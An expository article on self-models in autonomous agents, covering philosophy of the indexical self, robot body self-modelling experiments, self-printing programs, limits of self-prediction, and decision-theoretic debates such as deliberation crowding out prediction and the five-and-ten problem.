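# Theory of self in autonomous agents: how agents model, describe and reason about themselves, and what this does for decisions, trust and accountability

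## What a self-model is and what an agent uses it for

An autonomous agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal, without a person directing each step. Animals, some robots and a growing class of software fit this description. Researchers disagree about how much a system needs to count as an agent. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, compares how six fields use the word and finds that control theorists require little more than a target value and a feedback loop, while cognitive scientists look for memory and an explicit representation of goals.

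Many agents also carry information about themselves. A self-model is the information inside an agent that represents the agent itself and that the agent uses to predict or choose. A serial number stamped on a robot's casing is information about the robot, but it isn't part of a self-model if no process in the robot reads it. A self-description is a statement that an agent makes, to itself or to others, about what it is, can do or will do. Self-descriptions need not come from self-models. Subagdja and Tan (2019), in *Beyond Autonomy*, point out that designers of social robots can script a robot's talk about its feelings without basing it on a self-model.

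Suppose a firm posts a job moving its old billing records into a new accounting system. A software agent that looks for paid work, consisting of a language model with some tools and a memory, must decide whether to take it. If the agent bids, it has to promise a completion date and perhaps a standard of accuracy. When the work is over, the firm will want an account of the result, including why some records were lost. Even if the agent knew everything about billing records, without knowing anything about itself it would bid badly and make promises it couldn't be sure of keeping.

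### Five things a self-model may contain

The information about itself that such an agent could use falls into five kinds:

- Its body or abilities. For a robot this means limbs and joints, and some robots learn a model of these by moving. For the billing agent it means whether it can read the old file format, which tools it has, and how often it gets this sort of work right.
- Its place in the world: today's date, who the client is, which machine it is running on, and whether the database in front of it is the live one or a practice copy.
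- Its present internal states, such as whether it looked up the figure it has just written or guessed it.
- Its future choices. Will it still check every record on the last night, when checking is tedious and a better-paid job has turned up?
- The boundary of what counts as itself. The promise might bind only this running copy of the program, or every copy, or whatever version replaces it next month.

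An agent can have any of these and lack another. Suppose the billing agent has a well-tested record of its own skills but mistakes the live database for the practice copy. It will wreck the firm's records even though it knows what it can do. Another agent knows what it can do and where it is but forecasts its own diligence badly, so it promises a date that it could meet but won't. A third gets all of that right but cannot tell which entries it guessed, so its later account to the firm will be a reconstruction. The boundary can also go wrong separately. If an agent counts a helper program's skills as its own when it bids but treats the helper as an outsider when complaints arrive, it has given the firm two incompatible accounts of who took the job.

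Metzinger (2006), in *Reply to Gallagher*, discusses people with Cotard syndrome, a delusion in which patients may believe that their own body is dead. On his account, they still represent themselves as extended in space and able to act, but their self-model has lost its emotional layer.

Subagdja and Tan divide the self-model differently, into identity, embodiment, mind, relationships and memory. They put abilities and location under embodiment, and foresight under memory. They also give more weight to an agent's picture of how others see it. Their example is a robot playing hide-and-seek, which has to work out whether the seeker can see it. The billing agent needs something similar when it considers how the firm will interpret its promise. They concede that their categories are still intuitive. The five kinds above are also intuitive, and the only justification for separating them is that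 each can fail while the others hold.

### Information about oneself as oneself

A self-model needs more than true information that happens to be about the agent. The standard example comes from the philosopher John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each lap. Perry's belief that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess was true and about him, but he kept searching until he realized that he was that shopper. Then he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

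Perry argues that the belief that John Perry was making a mess explains why the shopper stopped only if he also believed that *he* was John Perry, which brings back the word "I". A shopper who had forgotten his own name could believe that John Perry was making a mess and keep going. A finer description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi", doesn't help unless the shopper believes that he is that philosopher. Pointing doesn't solve the problem either. Perry imagines the shopper seeing a man with a leaking sack in mirrors at the ends of the aisle. The shopper points and thinks, correctly, "he is making a mess", but doesn't realize that he is the man and speeds up to catch him.

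Indexicals are words such as "I", "now" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them, when and where. Perry calls beliefs about who one is, when it is and where one is "locating beliefs". A professor may believe all morning that the department meeting starts at noon, but he gets out of his chair only when he comes to believe that it starts now. Two lost campers can believe everything in the same guidebook and still disagree about which lake they are standing beside. Perry's solution separates what a person believes from the state he is in when he believes it. Anyone can believe of John Perry that he is making a mess, but people in the state they would express as "I am making a mess" look into their own carts, whoever they are. This state is what predicts their behavior.

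The billing agent could easily end up in the shopper's position. Suppose it is called Heron, but the part of the system that decides what to write next lacks that information. It reads in a shared log that Heron is writing duplicate entries, believes it, and goes looking for Heron, writing more duplicates as it goes. It would stop if it knew that it was Heron. Two running copies of one program are more like the campers, because they may hold exactly the same files even though only one of them took the job.

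Philosophers still dispute how much the example shows. Cappelen and Dever dismissed the entire topic as an illusion in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013). Perry has replied to them, and *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* judges the reply devastating. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintains that there are essential indexicals in his original sense. Ruth Millikan had argued earlier, in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), that in general an agent need not take account of the relation between an indexical and what it refers to in order to act. The dispute matters less for building an agent than it may seem, because some information about the agent has to feed the processes that choose its actions, whether or not the link takes the form of an "I". A name in a log does not do that by itself.

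### Metzinger, Graziano and Dennett

Several theories treat the human self as a model or something close to one. Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, holds that selves do not exist. He explains the experience of being someone by a model that the brain builds of the whole organism. The brain activates this model when it needs it to control the body and deal with the surroundings, as it does when a person wakes up in the morning.

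Metzinger's first illustration is phantom limbs. Some people who have lost an arm still feel it, and some of them feel that it is paralysed. The neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran had such patients put the good arm and the phantom into a box with a mirror, so that they seemed to see both hands, and asked them to move both at once. This could make them feel the phantom move. There was no arm to move, so the change must have been in the patients' models of their bodies. Metzinger holds that "I" refers to the whole system, with its brain, body and history, by way of the model's content. He complains that critics take him to mean that a person simply *is* a self-model.

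Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, proposes that one component of the self-model is a simplified model of attention, which the brain uses to help control its attention. He defines attention as the brain concentrating its processing on some signals at the expense of others. He named this model the attention schema, by analogy with the body schema that helps to control movement. A man holding an apple can report that his arm is outstretched and his hand is around the fruit, but not how many muscles the arm has, because the body schema leaves them out. The attention schema leaves out neurons in the same way, so when the man draws on it he reports a mental grasp of the apple that has no physical properties. Graziano thinks claims of subjective awareness are reports of this kind. The behavioural evidence is suggestive so far. People can direct attention to things they are not aware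 of seeing, but attention without awareness is less stable and adapts less well.

Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, compares the self to the centre of gravity of an object such as a chair. A centre of gravity has no physical property except its position. Nobody will find it by taking the chair apart, but it helps to predict when the chair will tip over. Dennett argues that a self is a similar abstraction, the point around which a person's story about themselves coheres. Dennett (2016), in *Artifactual selves*, denies that this makes the self an illusion, since dollars, poems and software are also not made of any material, though they depend on material things to carry them.

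Dennett argues that such a story can be written without a real self. He imagines a novel-writing computer whose first sentence introduces a narrator called Gilbert, then puts the computer on wheels and gives it a television camera. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, the story soon has Gilbert being hit by somebody who looks like you, and if you lock the robot in a closet, it calls for help. Dennett stipulates that the machine is not conscious, but its self-description is still informative because it tracks what happens to the robot.

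Dennett compares a self to a character in an unfinished series of novels. Some questions about the character have no answer until a reader asks and the novelist writes one. Similarly, if the billing firm asks why the agent dropped certain records, the agent may come up with a reason that played no part in dropping them.

Gilbert also shows why a self-model and conscious experience need separate treatment. Metzinger separates them using three orders of embodiment. His first-order example is Tarry II, a walking machine with no central processor and no representation of itself, whose gait comes from the interaction of its body with the ground. A second-order system has a single, explicit representation of itself as an embodied agent, which helps to explain how it behaves. He suggests some advanced robots, many primitive animals and possibly sleepwalkers as examples. A system consciously experiences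 itself as having a body only at the third order. Humans always have an unconscious body schema and reach the third order when awake or dreaming.

A good self-model is not, by itself, evidence that an agent feels anything. Metzinger sets further conditions even for the simplest consciousness. One is transparency, which *Precis of Being No One* describes as having a model of the world that the system cannot recognise as a model. Graziano's theory raises a different difficulty, since a machine with an attention schema would claim to be conscious but would have no way to check the claim. The billing agent can use all five kinds of information whichever theory is right.

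### Whether capable agency requires a self-model

Some argue that an agent needs a self when its surroundings change or contain opponents. In a fixed environment, a designer can work out the right responses beforehand. In other environments, the agent has to keep deciding where to put its effort and what to protect, and proponents argue that it can do this only by actively maintaining a self distinct from its environment. They draw analogies from biology and economics. A bacterium holds its internal ion concentrations steady while the water around it varies, and a firm holds together because coordinating people inside it costs less than contracting with each of them separately.

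An engineering version seems stronger. Controllers generally work better with a model of what they control, as an autopilot does with a model of the aeroplane's dynamics. An agent always acts through its own body, tools and habits, so a model of what it controls must include the agent itself.

The reply is that a simple controller can regulate itself without representing itself. Hallgren's main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that finds the shortest path through a maze to food. When researchers cut that path, it quickly finds the second-best one. Hallgren gives a control theorist's model of it:

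dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the density of protoplasm in one segment of the organism's network of tubes, and ρᵢ* is the target density for that segment, which depends on the nutrients available. The sum runs over neighbouring segments. The constant α sets how strongly a segment corrects its own error, and β sets how fast material spreads between neighbours. No term in the equation stands for the slime mould. The equation explains less than Hallgren claims. With the targets held fixed, the densities only settle into a single steady state, so any choice between paths must come from how the targets respond to food. But that response needn't involve a self-model either.

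The bacterium supports the critics more than the defenders, because it can maintain a difference between itself and the water without representing that difference. The argument from robustness shows that an agent must maintain such a difference, but gives no reason to think it must also represent it. Subagdja and Tan, who want agents to have selves, grant that an agent running on simple pre-programmed rules can still count as autonomous.

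Some of the dispute is about what counts as an agent. By the definition the cognitive scientists in Hallgren's survey use, the slime mould is not an agent and so is not a counterexample. There is also a real limit to what feedback can do. Hallgren finds that the control model predicts well in stable environments with familiar disturbances, but that it doesn't include learning from one trial to the next.

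The billing agent illustrates that limit. A fixed rule, such as bidding on any job that involves spreadsheets, could serve it as well as a self-model if the rule's designer knew what the agent could do. The designer, rather than the agent, would then hold the knowledge of the agent's abilities. But if the agent loses one of its tools, the rule no longer matches what it can do. To bid well after that, the agent has to recognize that it is failing because it has changed and not because the jobs are harder, and a single error signal cannot distinguish the two. The general claim that capable agency requires a self-model therefore looks false, but an agent plausibly needs one when its abilities change in ways its designer did not foresee. Experiments can test this narrower claim, and a robot that has just lost part of a leg is a good first case.

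## How robots learn models of their own bodies

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, then at Cornell University, built a four-legged robot that worked out the layout of its own body and found a new way to move after losing the lower part of a leg. The robot had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured the tilt of its trunk. Its program started with no information about how the limbs fitted together, but it had a physics simulator in which it could build simplified robots with eight limbs in any flat arrangement. Each simulated robot was a candidate self-model.

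The program learned in a loop:

1. The robot makes an arbitrary movement and records how its trunk tilts.
2. The program searches for simulated bodies that would have tilted the same way under the same commands, and keeps 15 of them.
3. It looks for the movement on which the 15 candidates disagree most. Suppose some candidates have a certain leg attached to the trunk and the others have it hanging from another leg. A movement that tilts both kinds equally is useless, but one that would tip only the first kind can rule out one group or the other.
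4. The robot makes that movement and the program refits the candidates to everything recorded so far. The cycle repeats until the robot has made 16 movements.
5. The program takes the most accurate candidate, tries out gaits on it in simulation, and has the robot perform the best one.

Each run took roughly 250,000 simulations, but simulated falls don't damage the robot. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover can't rely on hundreds of thousands of physical trials, because "it may damage itself further or fall off a cliff."

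To test whether choosing the movements mattered, the team compared the loop with two versions that used random movements. All three used 16 movements and similar computing effort, and the team ran each 30 times before the damage and 30 times after.

| Source of the data | Runs with the correct layout | Mean model error | Mean error in the damaged leg's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random movements, then fitting | 7 of 30 | 9.62 cm | 5.60 cm |
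| Random movements, refitting after each | 8 of 30 | 9.70 cm | 4.55 cm |
| Movements chosen to separate the candidates | 13 of 30 | 7.31 cm | 2.17 cm |

The differences in average error are too large to be due to chance, though the difference between thirteen correct layouts and eight could be. Refitting the model after each movement made little difference unless the program also chose the next movement.

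Even so, more than half the runs with chosen movements got the layout wrong, and a robot in the field has no correct layout to compare its models with. It can check how much its candidate models disagree, and runs with less disagreement tended to have less error, though the correlation was modest (0.425). The team planned gaits with the best model from the run whose candidates agreed most. These gaits generally carried the robot forward, though not by exactly the predicted distances, whereas random gaits showed no forward trend.

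The damage test was easier than learning from scratch because the program began with its best existing model, kept the layout fixed and changed only the sizes of the limbs. It could represent a shortened leg, but not one reattached somewhere else.

### Learning the body's shape from cameras

A simulator has the laws of mechanics built in, and somebody has to write it. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, replaced it with a neural network for a robot arm with four modelled joints. The network computes

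s = F(X, A)

where X is a point in space, A is the set of joint angles, and s is zero when the point lies on the robot's surface. To touch a ball, the planner searches for joint angles that bring s close to zero at points on the ball. To avoid an obstacle, it rejects angles that do the same for points on the obstacle.

The training data were joint angles paired with three-dimensional scans from five depth cameras around the arm. The resulting model was accurate to about one percent of the workspace. In 100 simulated tasks that required reaching around a block, the planner proposed 95 paths that it predicted would avoid collisions, and 92 of them did.

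The team then unplugged one of the physical arm's motors, so that a joint stuck at 90 degrees, and in a separate test attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. In both tests, the program detected a change because the gap between the predicted and observed shapes grew sharply. To diagnose the change, it used the model to search for the joint angles that best explained the scanned shape. With the motor unplugged, the search kept returning about 90 degrees for that joint whatever the command, so the program could identify the broken motor. With the stick attached, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the motors were working and the body must have changed shape. This diagnosis assumes that only one of the two problems has occurred, and the team left combined damage for later work.

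*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023) uses only one ordinary camera. Its network takes the same inputs but predicts whether the body occupies each point and whether the camera can see it there. The program adds up these predictions along each line of sight to produce a silhouette, which it compares with the real one. The designers supplied the geometry of the first two joints, so the method still relies on some prior knowledge. Using the model, a real arm traced a spiral and steered around obstacles. The team then swapped in a bent link, saw the predicted silhouette diverge from the real one, and retrained the model on between 10 and 10,000 new images. The errors fell, but the team shows the improvement only as curves and gives no figure for how well the arm worked afterwards.

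The 2006 robot needed few movements because it chose informative ones, but neither team kept this step. Chen's team moved its arm at random, Hu's stepped its arm through a grid of joint angles, and each collected thousands of poses. Chen's 7,888 poses took about eight seconds each, or over 17 hours in total. The counts aren't directly comparable with the 2006 robot's, because the newer models describe a body in far more detail than its 15 stick figures did. Still, Chen's team suggests choosing informative movements to reduce the data collection needed.

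### A good picture can hide a bad model

Hu and his co-authors tested their model's accuracy on two-dimensional images and list this as a limitation. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, October 2026) shows how serious this limitation can be. It compares two models of a simulated seven-joint arm that were identical except for the positions and directions of the joint axes. One model's axes came from images and the other's from measurements of where the hand went. The two models produced images of nearly the same quality, but the first model's average error in predicting the hand's position was 34.19 mm, 13.7 times the second's 2.49 mm. Changing the background from white to black reversed which model scored better on images.

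Planning with the model didn't expose the fault either. The solver found joint angles that, by each model's calculations, put the hand within about 0.03 mm of each reaching target. When the arm carried out the commands, it missed by 2.28 mm on average using the model with measured axes and 7.64 mm using the one with image-based axes.

This weakens the case for detecting damage through self-prediction errors. The method works only when the robot compares its predictions with something the damage affects. A stuck joint is obvious in a silhouette, but a slightly shifted axis may not be, even if it ruins the robot's aim. Errors in the earlier joints also add up at the hand. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) reports that its model failed to reconstruct the end of the arm accurately, for this sort of reason.

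Chen and Tan's method also provides the best evidence of how well a learned model works on real hardware. On a six-joint arm, it predicted the hand's position with a median error of 6.4 mm, against 11.7 mm for a calibrated version of the standard model. But when the arm reached for the 12 targets that both models could handle, it missed by 6.0 mm with the learned model and 4.8 mm with the standard one, before any correction from outside measurements. The learned model also had to be given the order in which the joints connect. For an undamaged arm with good factory specifications, a learned self-model is therefore competitive with the standard model but not clearly better.

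### What makes it a model of oneself

A robot could use the same loop to model a crate, by pushing it and refitting the model to the results. A body model differs because its inputs are the robot's own motor commands, or the joint angles they produce. The planner can therefore use the model to predict the outcome of any movement before the robot makes it. Each movement, whatever its purpose, also provides a new comparison between prediction and outcome, while a crate model is tested only when the robot interacts with the crate.

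This still assumes that the robot has modelled the right body. Two robots from the same factory have the same shape, so an accurate model of the shape could have come from watching either. The robot would then be like Perry's shopper, who didn't know that he was the man with the torn sack.

*Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns which of two bodies in a camera image is its own robot, a humanoid with 29 joints, without labels identifying either body. The program learns to tell whether a set of joint angles and an image come from the same moment. If they do, the angles should match one of the bodies; if they don't, the angles will probably match neither. Learning this distinction also teaches the program which body to attend to. It picked the right body in 99.69% of tests when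 the other body was a human and 99.50% when it was an identical simulated robot. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, given the image and joint angles without special training, scored between 43% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

The program then used the body it had picked to learn a three-dimensional self-model, and mistakes in the first stage made this model less accurate. The overlap between predicted and true silhouettes fell from 0.90 to 0.72 when the team deliberately mislabelled 30% of the training images, and to 0.11 when they mislabelled half. With the correctly trained model, the real robot reached within 100 mm of a target, close enough to switch on a touch-sensitive lamp, in 44 of 50 attempts.

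The team defines the self as the visible body whose configuration changes in agreement with the robot's internal state. This definition seems right for most purposes, but a second robot performing the same routine in sync would also meet it. The first robot could tell its own body from the other's by making a movement the other was unlikely to copy, which would bring back the 2006 robot's method of choosing movements as tests.

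### Whether a robot needs one to recover

Some damaged robots recover by searching for a gait that works, without finding out what broke. The previous section therefore seems to have gone too far in suggesting that an agent plausibly needs a self-model when its abilities change in ways its designer did not foresee. One such method searches a map of possible behaviours computed before the damage. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) proposes a benchmark for recovering without a diagnosis or a map, in which each search method gets the robot's normal gait and nine trials on the damaged body.

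The better argument for a self-model is that the robot can reuse it. Once corrected, the model helps with later problems as well as the current one, whereas a new gait solves only one. In *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to walk using only its self-model for practice, then trained it to jump with the same model and no new movement data. Across six simulated robots, the self-model's advantage over learning each task directly grew with the number of joints (R² = 0.90). The sample is small and the robots differed in other ways too, but the trend makes sense because more joints give a robot more ways to move, which it would otherwise have to relearn for every task.

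A similar separation may also arise without being designed. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, trained one neural network to make a simulated four-legged robot walk, turn on the spot and hop, in repeated cycles. The largest group of neurons that were active together changed less between tasks than the rest of the network. This difference was much smaller in networks trained only to walk. Damaging the stable group also hurt performance more than damaging an equally large part of the rest. The team calls this group a minimal self because, it argues, the agent is the only thing all the tasks have in common, but it explicitly does not claim self-awareness. However, the tasks also shared gravity and the floor, which the stable neurons could encode. Keeping the tasks fixed while changing the body would be a better test.

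### When the model goes out of date

A self-model helps only if the robot can correct it before the body changes again. The network built by Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues took about a day to train from scratch. After damage to the robot, it needed 50 new examples, which would take nearly seven minutes to collect at the usual rate, and about eight minutes of further training. That is fast enough for an arm with a broken motor, but it may be too slow for soft robots, which work by deforming and whose moving parts can wear out after hours or even minutes of continuous use.

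Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, point out that a partly broken machine may deteriorate further while it is still relearning. They built a soft wrist that senses forces through six flexible plastic lattices. To shorten relearning, they trained a network in advance to predict forces under many kinds of damage, using about six hours of data from intact and deliberately damaged lattices. After new damage, the program only has to find the mixture of 30 stored predictions that best fits a minute of new data, and this computation takes 4.5 seconds.

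In a test of tracing a curved surface by touch, the undamaged wrist kept contact for 85% of the path. With one lattice burned and another cut, it failed before reaching the end, but after relearning it again kept contact for 85%. The wrist also had to relearn after repairs, because gluing a cut lattice left it stiffer or softer than before. The speed of relearning depends on whether the new damage resembles a mixture of earlier damage, and on having outside force measurements to fit the model to.

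Most of the visual methods similarly depend on outside help. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that a robot cannot step outside its body to look at it. These experiments instead used cameras placed in the room to observe the robot.

Even an up-to-date body model leaves out most of what an agent might need to know about itself. The humanoid's model covers shape but not weight or balance, so the team had to hold the robot up while it copied a person's whole-body movements. None of these models represents the robot's goals or what it knows, and an agent without limbs, such as one built on a language model, has to assess its skills by other means. The models also can't predict the robot's decisions, because they take the movement as an input. A model can predict where the hand will go if the robot issues a command to raise its arm, but not whether the robot will issue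 that command. To predict that, the robot would need a model of the program that chooses its movements, which itself uses the body model.

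## How a program can describe itself, and where self-prediction fails

A robot's model of the program that chooses its movements would presumably be part of that program. An old objection to complete self-description is that the description must cover every part of the program, including itself, so it must contain a description of itself, which must contain another, without end. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make the related point that "an agent can't fit inside its own head." An agent that is part of the world it reasons about would need a self-model as big as the whole agent to model that world in every detail.

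A program can describe its own text in full without storing a complete copy of it, because it can store part of the text and compute the rest.

### A program that prints itself

A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own source code. It can't consist of just the command "print" followed by text in quotation marks, because such a program prints only the quoted text and leaves out the command. Adding the command to the quoted text makes the program longer too, so the output is still too short.

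The following method works:

1. Divide the program into data, which is a piece of text in quotation marks, and instructions.
2. Let the data be the text of the whole program, with a blank where the data belongs. The blank stops the regress, because the data no longer has to contain itself.
3. Let the instructions use the data twice, once as a template and once, in quotation marks, as the text that fills the template's blank.
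4. Print the result.

In the programming language Python, this can be done in one line:

```
s = 's = @; print(s.replace(chr(64), repr(s)))'; print(s.replace(chr(64), repr(s)))
```

The data is the text between the quotation marks, stored as s, and the @ is the blank. The command repr(s) produces s with quotation marks around it, and replace puts the result into the blank. The instructions refer to the @ by its code number, 64, because replace would also fill a second @ in the template. When run, the program prints exactly the line above.

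Once a program has assembled its own text, it can print it, count its characters or check it for errors. The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, his recursion theorem, in 1938. For any procedure that a computer can carry out on the text of a program, there is a program that carries out that procedure on its own text. A programmer can therefore include "get my own code" as a step in any program. The billing agent could use such a step to check whether its code includes a routine for reading the client's old files. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that two programs can also use this technique to access each other's code.

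However, a program's text doesn't include the contents of its memory during a run. The objection is stronger here, because a memory of fixed size can't hold a literal copy of everything in it plus anything else. A running program can still keep track of part of its state. Valitutti and Trautteur (2017), in *Providing Self-Aware Systems with Reflexivity*, designed an interpreter, a program that carries out another program's instructions, to do this continuously. At each step it retrieves the current instruction and the whole program's code, then runs the instruction a second time in a parallel process that can use this information. They built a small prototype, but every instruction runs twice, and they leave open whether the extra computation would be practical for a complex program.

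### Why an agent's code doesn't tell it what it will do

An agent with its complete code might seem able to work out its next act. To see why this fails in general, suppose somebody claims to have written a forecaster, a procedure that reads the text of any program facing a job offer and correctly reports whether the program will bid or pass. Kleene's theorem lets us build a contrary agent, which does the following:

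1. It gets its own text.
2. It runs the forecaster on that text.
3. If the forecast is "bid", it passes. If the forecast is "pass", it bids.

Both forecasts are false. The forecaster might also never finish. If it simulates the agent, it has to simulate the agent running the forecaster, which simulates the agent, and so on forever. So no forecaster is right about every program. Rice's theorem extends this result to any question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for every program.

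If the forecaster finishes, an outsider can predict what the contrary agent will do by running a copy of it. The forecaster's own prediction fails because the agent uses it to choose what to do. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping the final route of an unfinished road when the builders will read the map and build something else. The map can be accurate only if the builders don't see it.

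They also describe the opposite danger, a forecast that makes itself true. Suppose the billing agent would bid if it learned that it was going to bid, and pass if it learned that it was going to pass. Either forecast would be accurate, so whoever chose which one it learned would control what it did. The agent can defend itself by deciding in advance how it will respond to each forecast.

Most agents have no reason to defy a prediction of their own behavior, but they still can't finish an exact simulation of their own decision in time to use it. Suppose an agent takes T steps from the start of its decision until it acts, and that before acting it simulates this whole run step by step. Simulating each step takes at least one step, so the simulation takes at least T steps, and acting on the result takes at least one more. The run would then last at least T + 1 steps, which contradicts the assumption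 of T steps.

The economist Ken Binmore, quoted by Fallenstein and colleagues, made a similar point about games. A general-purpose computer can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game. Valitutti and Trautteur's interpreter doesn't get around this limit. Its second process keeps in step with the first, so it can track what the program is doing but doesn't run ahead of it.

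A program can still sometimes predict its own output without fully simulating itself. If its code rejects every job below $50, it can forecast its reply to a $40 offer from that rule alone. A faster computer can simulate a slower agent, and an agent can simulate a simpler version of itself or extrapolate from its past choices. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how well language models predict themselves. But an approximate shortcut can justify at most a probability, and some philosophers deny that an agent should assign probabilities to its own choices while it is still deciding.

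### Whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its options

Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent choosing among options doesn't give any of them a probability of zero or one, and the strong thesis is that it doesn't give them probabilities at all. Both concern the choice the agent is making now, and Levi allows forecasts of later choices. According to Liu and Price, some writers treat the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction as almost a platitude, while others think it is clearly false.

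Wolfgang Spohn argued for the strong thesis in 1977 on the grounds that such probabilities have no use. Suppose the billing agent is deciding whether to check every record or only a sample. It compares the consequences of each option and takes the one it prefers. It doesn't use the probability that it will check every record. Spohn concludes that decision theory, which uses probabilities to explain choices, should leave this one out.

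Rabinowicz also argues that bets can't measure an agent's probabilities for its own acts. Philosophers often measure someone's probability for an event by the bets they would accept. If you would pay up to $7 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, your probability of rain is 0.7. Now suppose the billing agent prefers checking a sample, and would need a gain of more than $4 to check everything instead. If a ticket costs $10 and pays $15 when the agent checks everything, the agent should buy it and check everything, because it gains $5. It should refuse a ticket that costs $4 and pays $6, because the gain is only $2. The price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases. The agent's willingness to bet depends on the gain and not on this ratio, so the ratio can't measure a probability.

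Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives the most developed argument against agents assigning probabilities to their own options while deliberating. Suppose an agent prefers option *a* to option *b* and is offered a ticket that pays a prize if it chooses *a*. It can buy the ticket and choose *a*, and it comes out no worse as long as the price is no higher than the prize. The ticket's fair price is therefore the whole prize, which means the agent is certain, with probability one, that it will choose *a*. But Levi holds that an option isn't open to an agent that is certain it won't take it. Only the best options would then be open, and rules of rational choice would never rule anything out. To avoid this result, Levi gives up the probabilities. He calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, though he doesn't think that having them is contradictory.

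Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to do two things together but not one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he might stay in his lane. Similarly, an agent that might not choose *a* shouldn't pay as much for the ticket as the prize is worth. Levi replies that the agent controls both the purchase and the choice, so it has no doubt that it will choose *a*. If it does have doubts, he thinks, it isn't treating *a* as something it can choose. They disagree about whether an agent can control an act and still be unsure whether it will do it.

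*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek, 2016) argues that an agent can assign probabilities to its own choices while it is still deliberating. The agent may doubt its own rationality. Even if it is sure it will choose the best option, it may not yet know which option that is, and it deliberates to find out. An ideal reasoner might see the answer at once, but then it wouldn't need to deliberate. This argument seems decisive for any agent that needs time to compute. Hájek adds that diners who are certain they will order red wine are still able to order white.

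Rabinowicz and Hájek both respond to the betting arguments by denying that probabilities are always betting rates. Hájek is nearly certain that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less certain if he stood to win a million dollars for it, because he would lie awake worrying. A bet on one's own act interferes in a similar way, by adding a reason to do it. To avoid this, Rabinowicz proposes that the agent agree to a price for a ticket on its own act without any idea whether it will have to buy or sell the ticket. If the prize is $10 and the agent's probability is 0.6, only a price of $6 protects it from an expected loss whether it buys or sells. The price would then reveal the probability without giving the agent a motive to act either way. Rabinowicz concedes that this would hardly ever work in practice.

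The best argument against the strong thesis is that it requires an agent to lose beliefs when it learns more. Hájek imagines someone who knows a great deal about an unidentified person's decision and has assigned probabilities to that person's options. Then, like Perry's shopper, they discover that they are that person. It would be odd if this discovery forced them to give up those probabilities. An agent would also have to give up probabilities for some events that depend on its choice. If the billing agent is certain that the client will complain if and only if it checks just a sample, it can't assign a probability to a complaint without assigning one to its own choice.

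These probabilities also have uses that Spohn overlooked. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent can save effort by not thinking long about an unattractive option that it is unlikely to choose. He also points out that an agent's expected payoffs can depend on how likely it is to choose each option, so its forecast of its choice can change which option looks better. Suppose a rival is good at guessing which of two jobs the billing agent will bid on, and underbids it there. As the agent leans towards one job, the rival becomes more likely to bid on that job too, so the other job looks better.

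Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks Hájek reconciles deliberation with prediction too easily. She compares two people who each have a 30% chance of running a marathon. One has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. The other trains reliably but needs to win a place in a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the first person would be wrong to treat giving up as something that might just happen to her, like losing the lottery. She can use her record to decide how to train, perhaps by finding people to support her, without treating it as settling whether she will train.

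The strong thesis therefore looks false, but Spohn is right that an option's probability isn't in itself a reason for or against it. The weak thesis also has some support from mathematics. The usual formula for the probability of an outcome B if the agent does A is

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If the agent is certain that it won't do A, both numbers on the right are zero, and the formula gives no answer. An agent that reasons by proof can do worse, because it may get a definite but wrong answer.

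### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent whose only goal is to get as much money as possible must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent has its own code and the code of its world, which pays out the value of whichever bill it takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "If I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

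This looks safe, because one wouldn't expect a proof that the five is better. But if the agent searches for long enough, it will take the five. In logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Let P be the statement "If I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0." The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the five, because 5 is greater than 0.
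2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is also true, whatever the ten would have paid.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this from its own code.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

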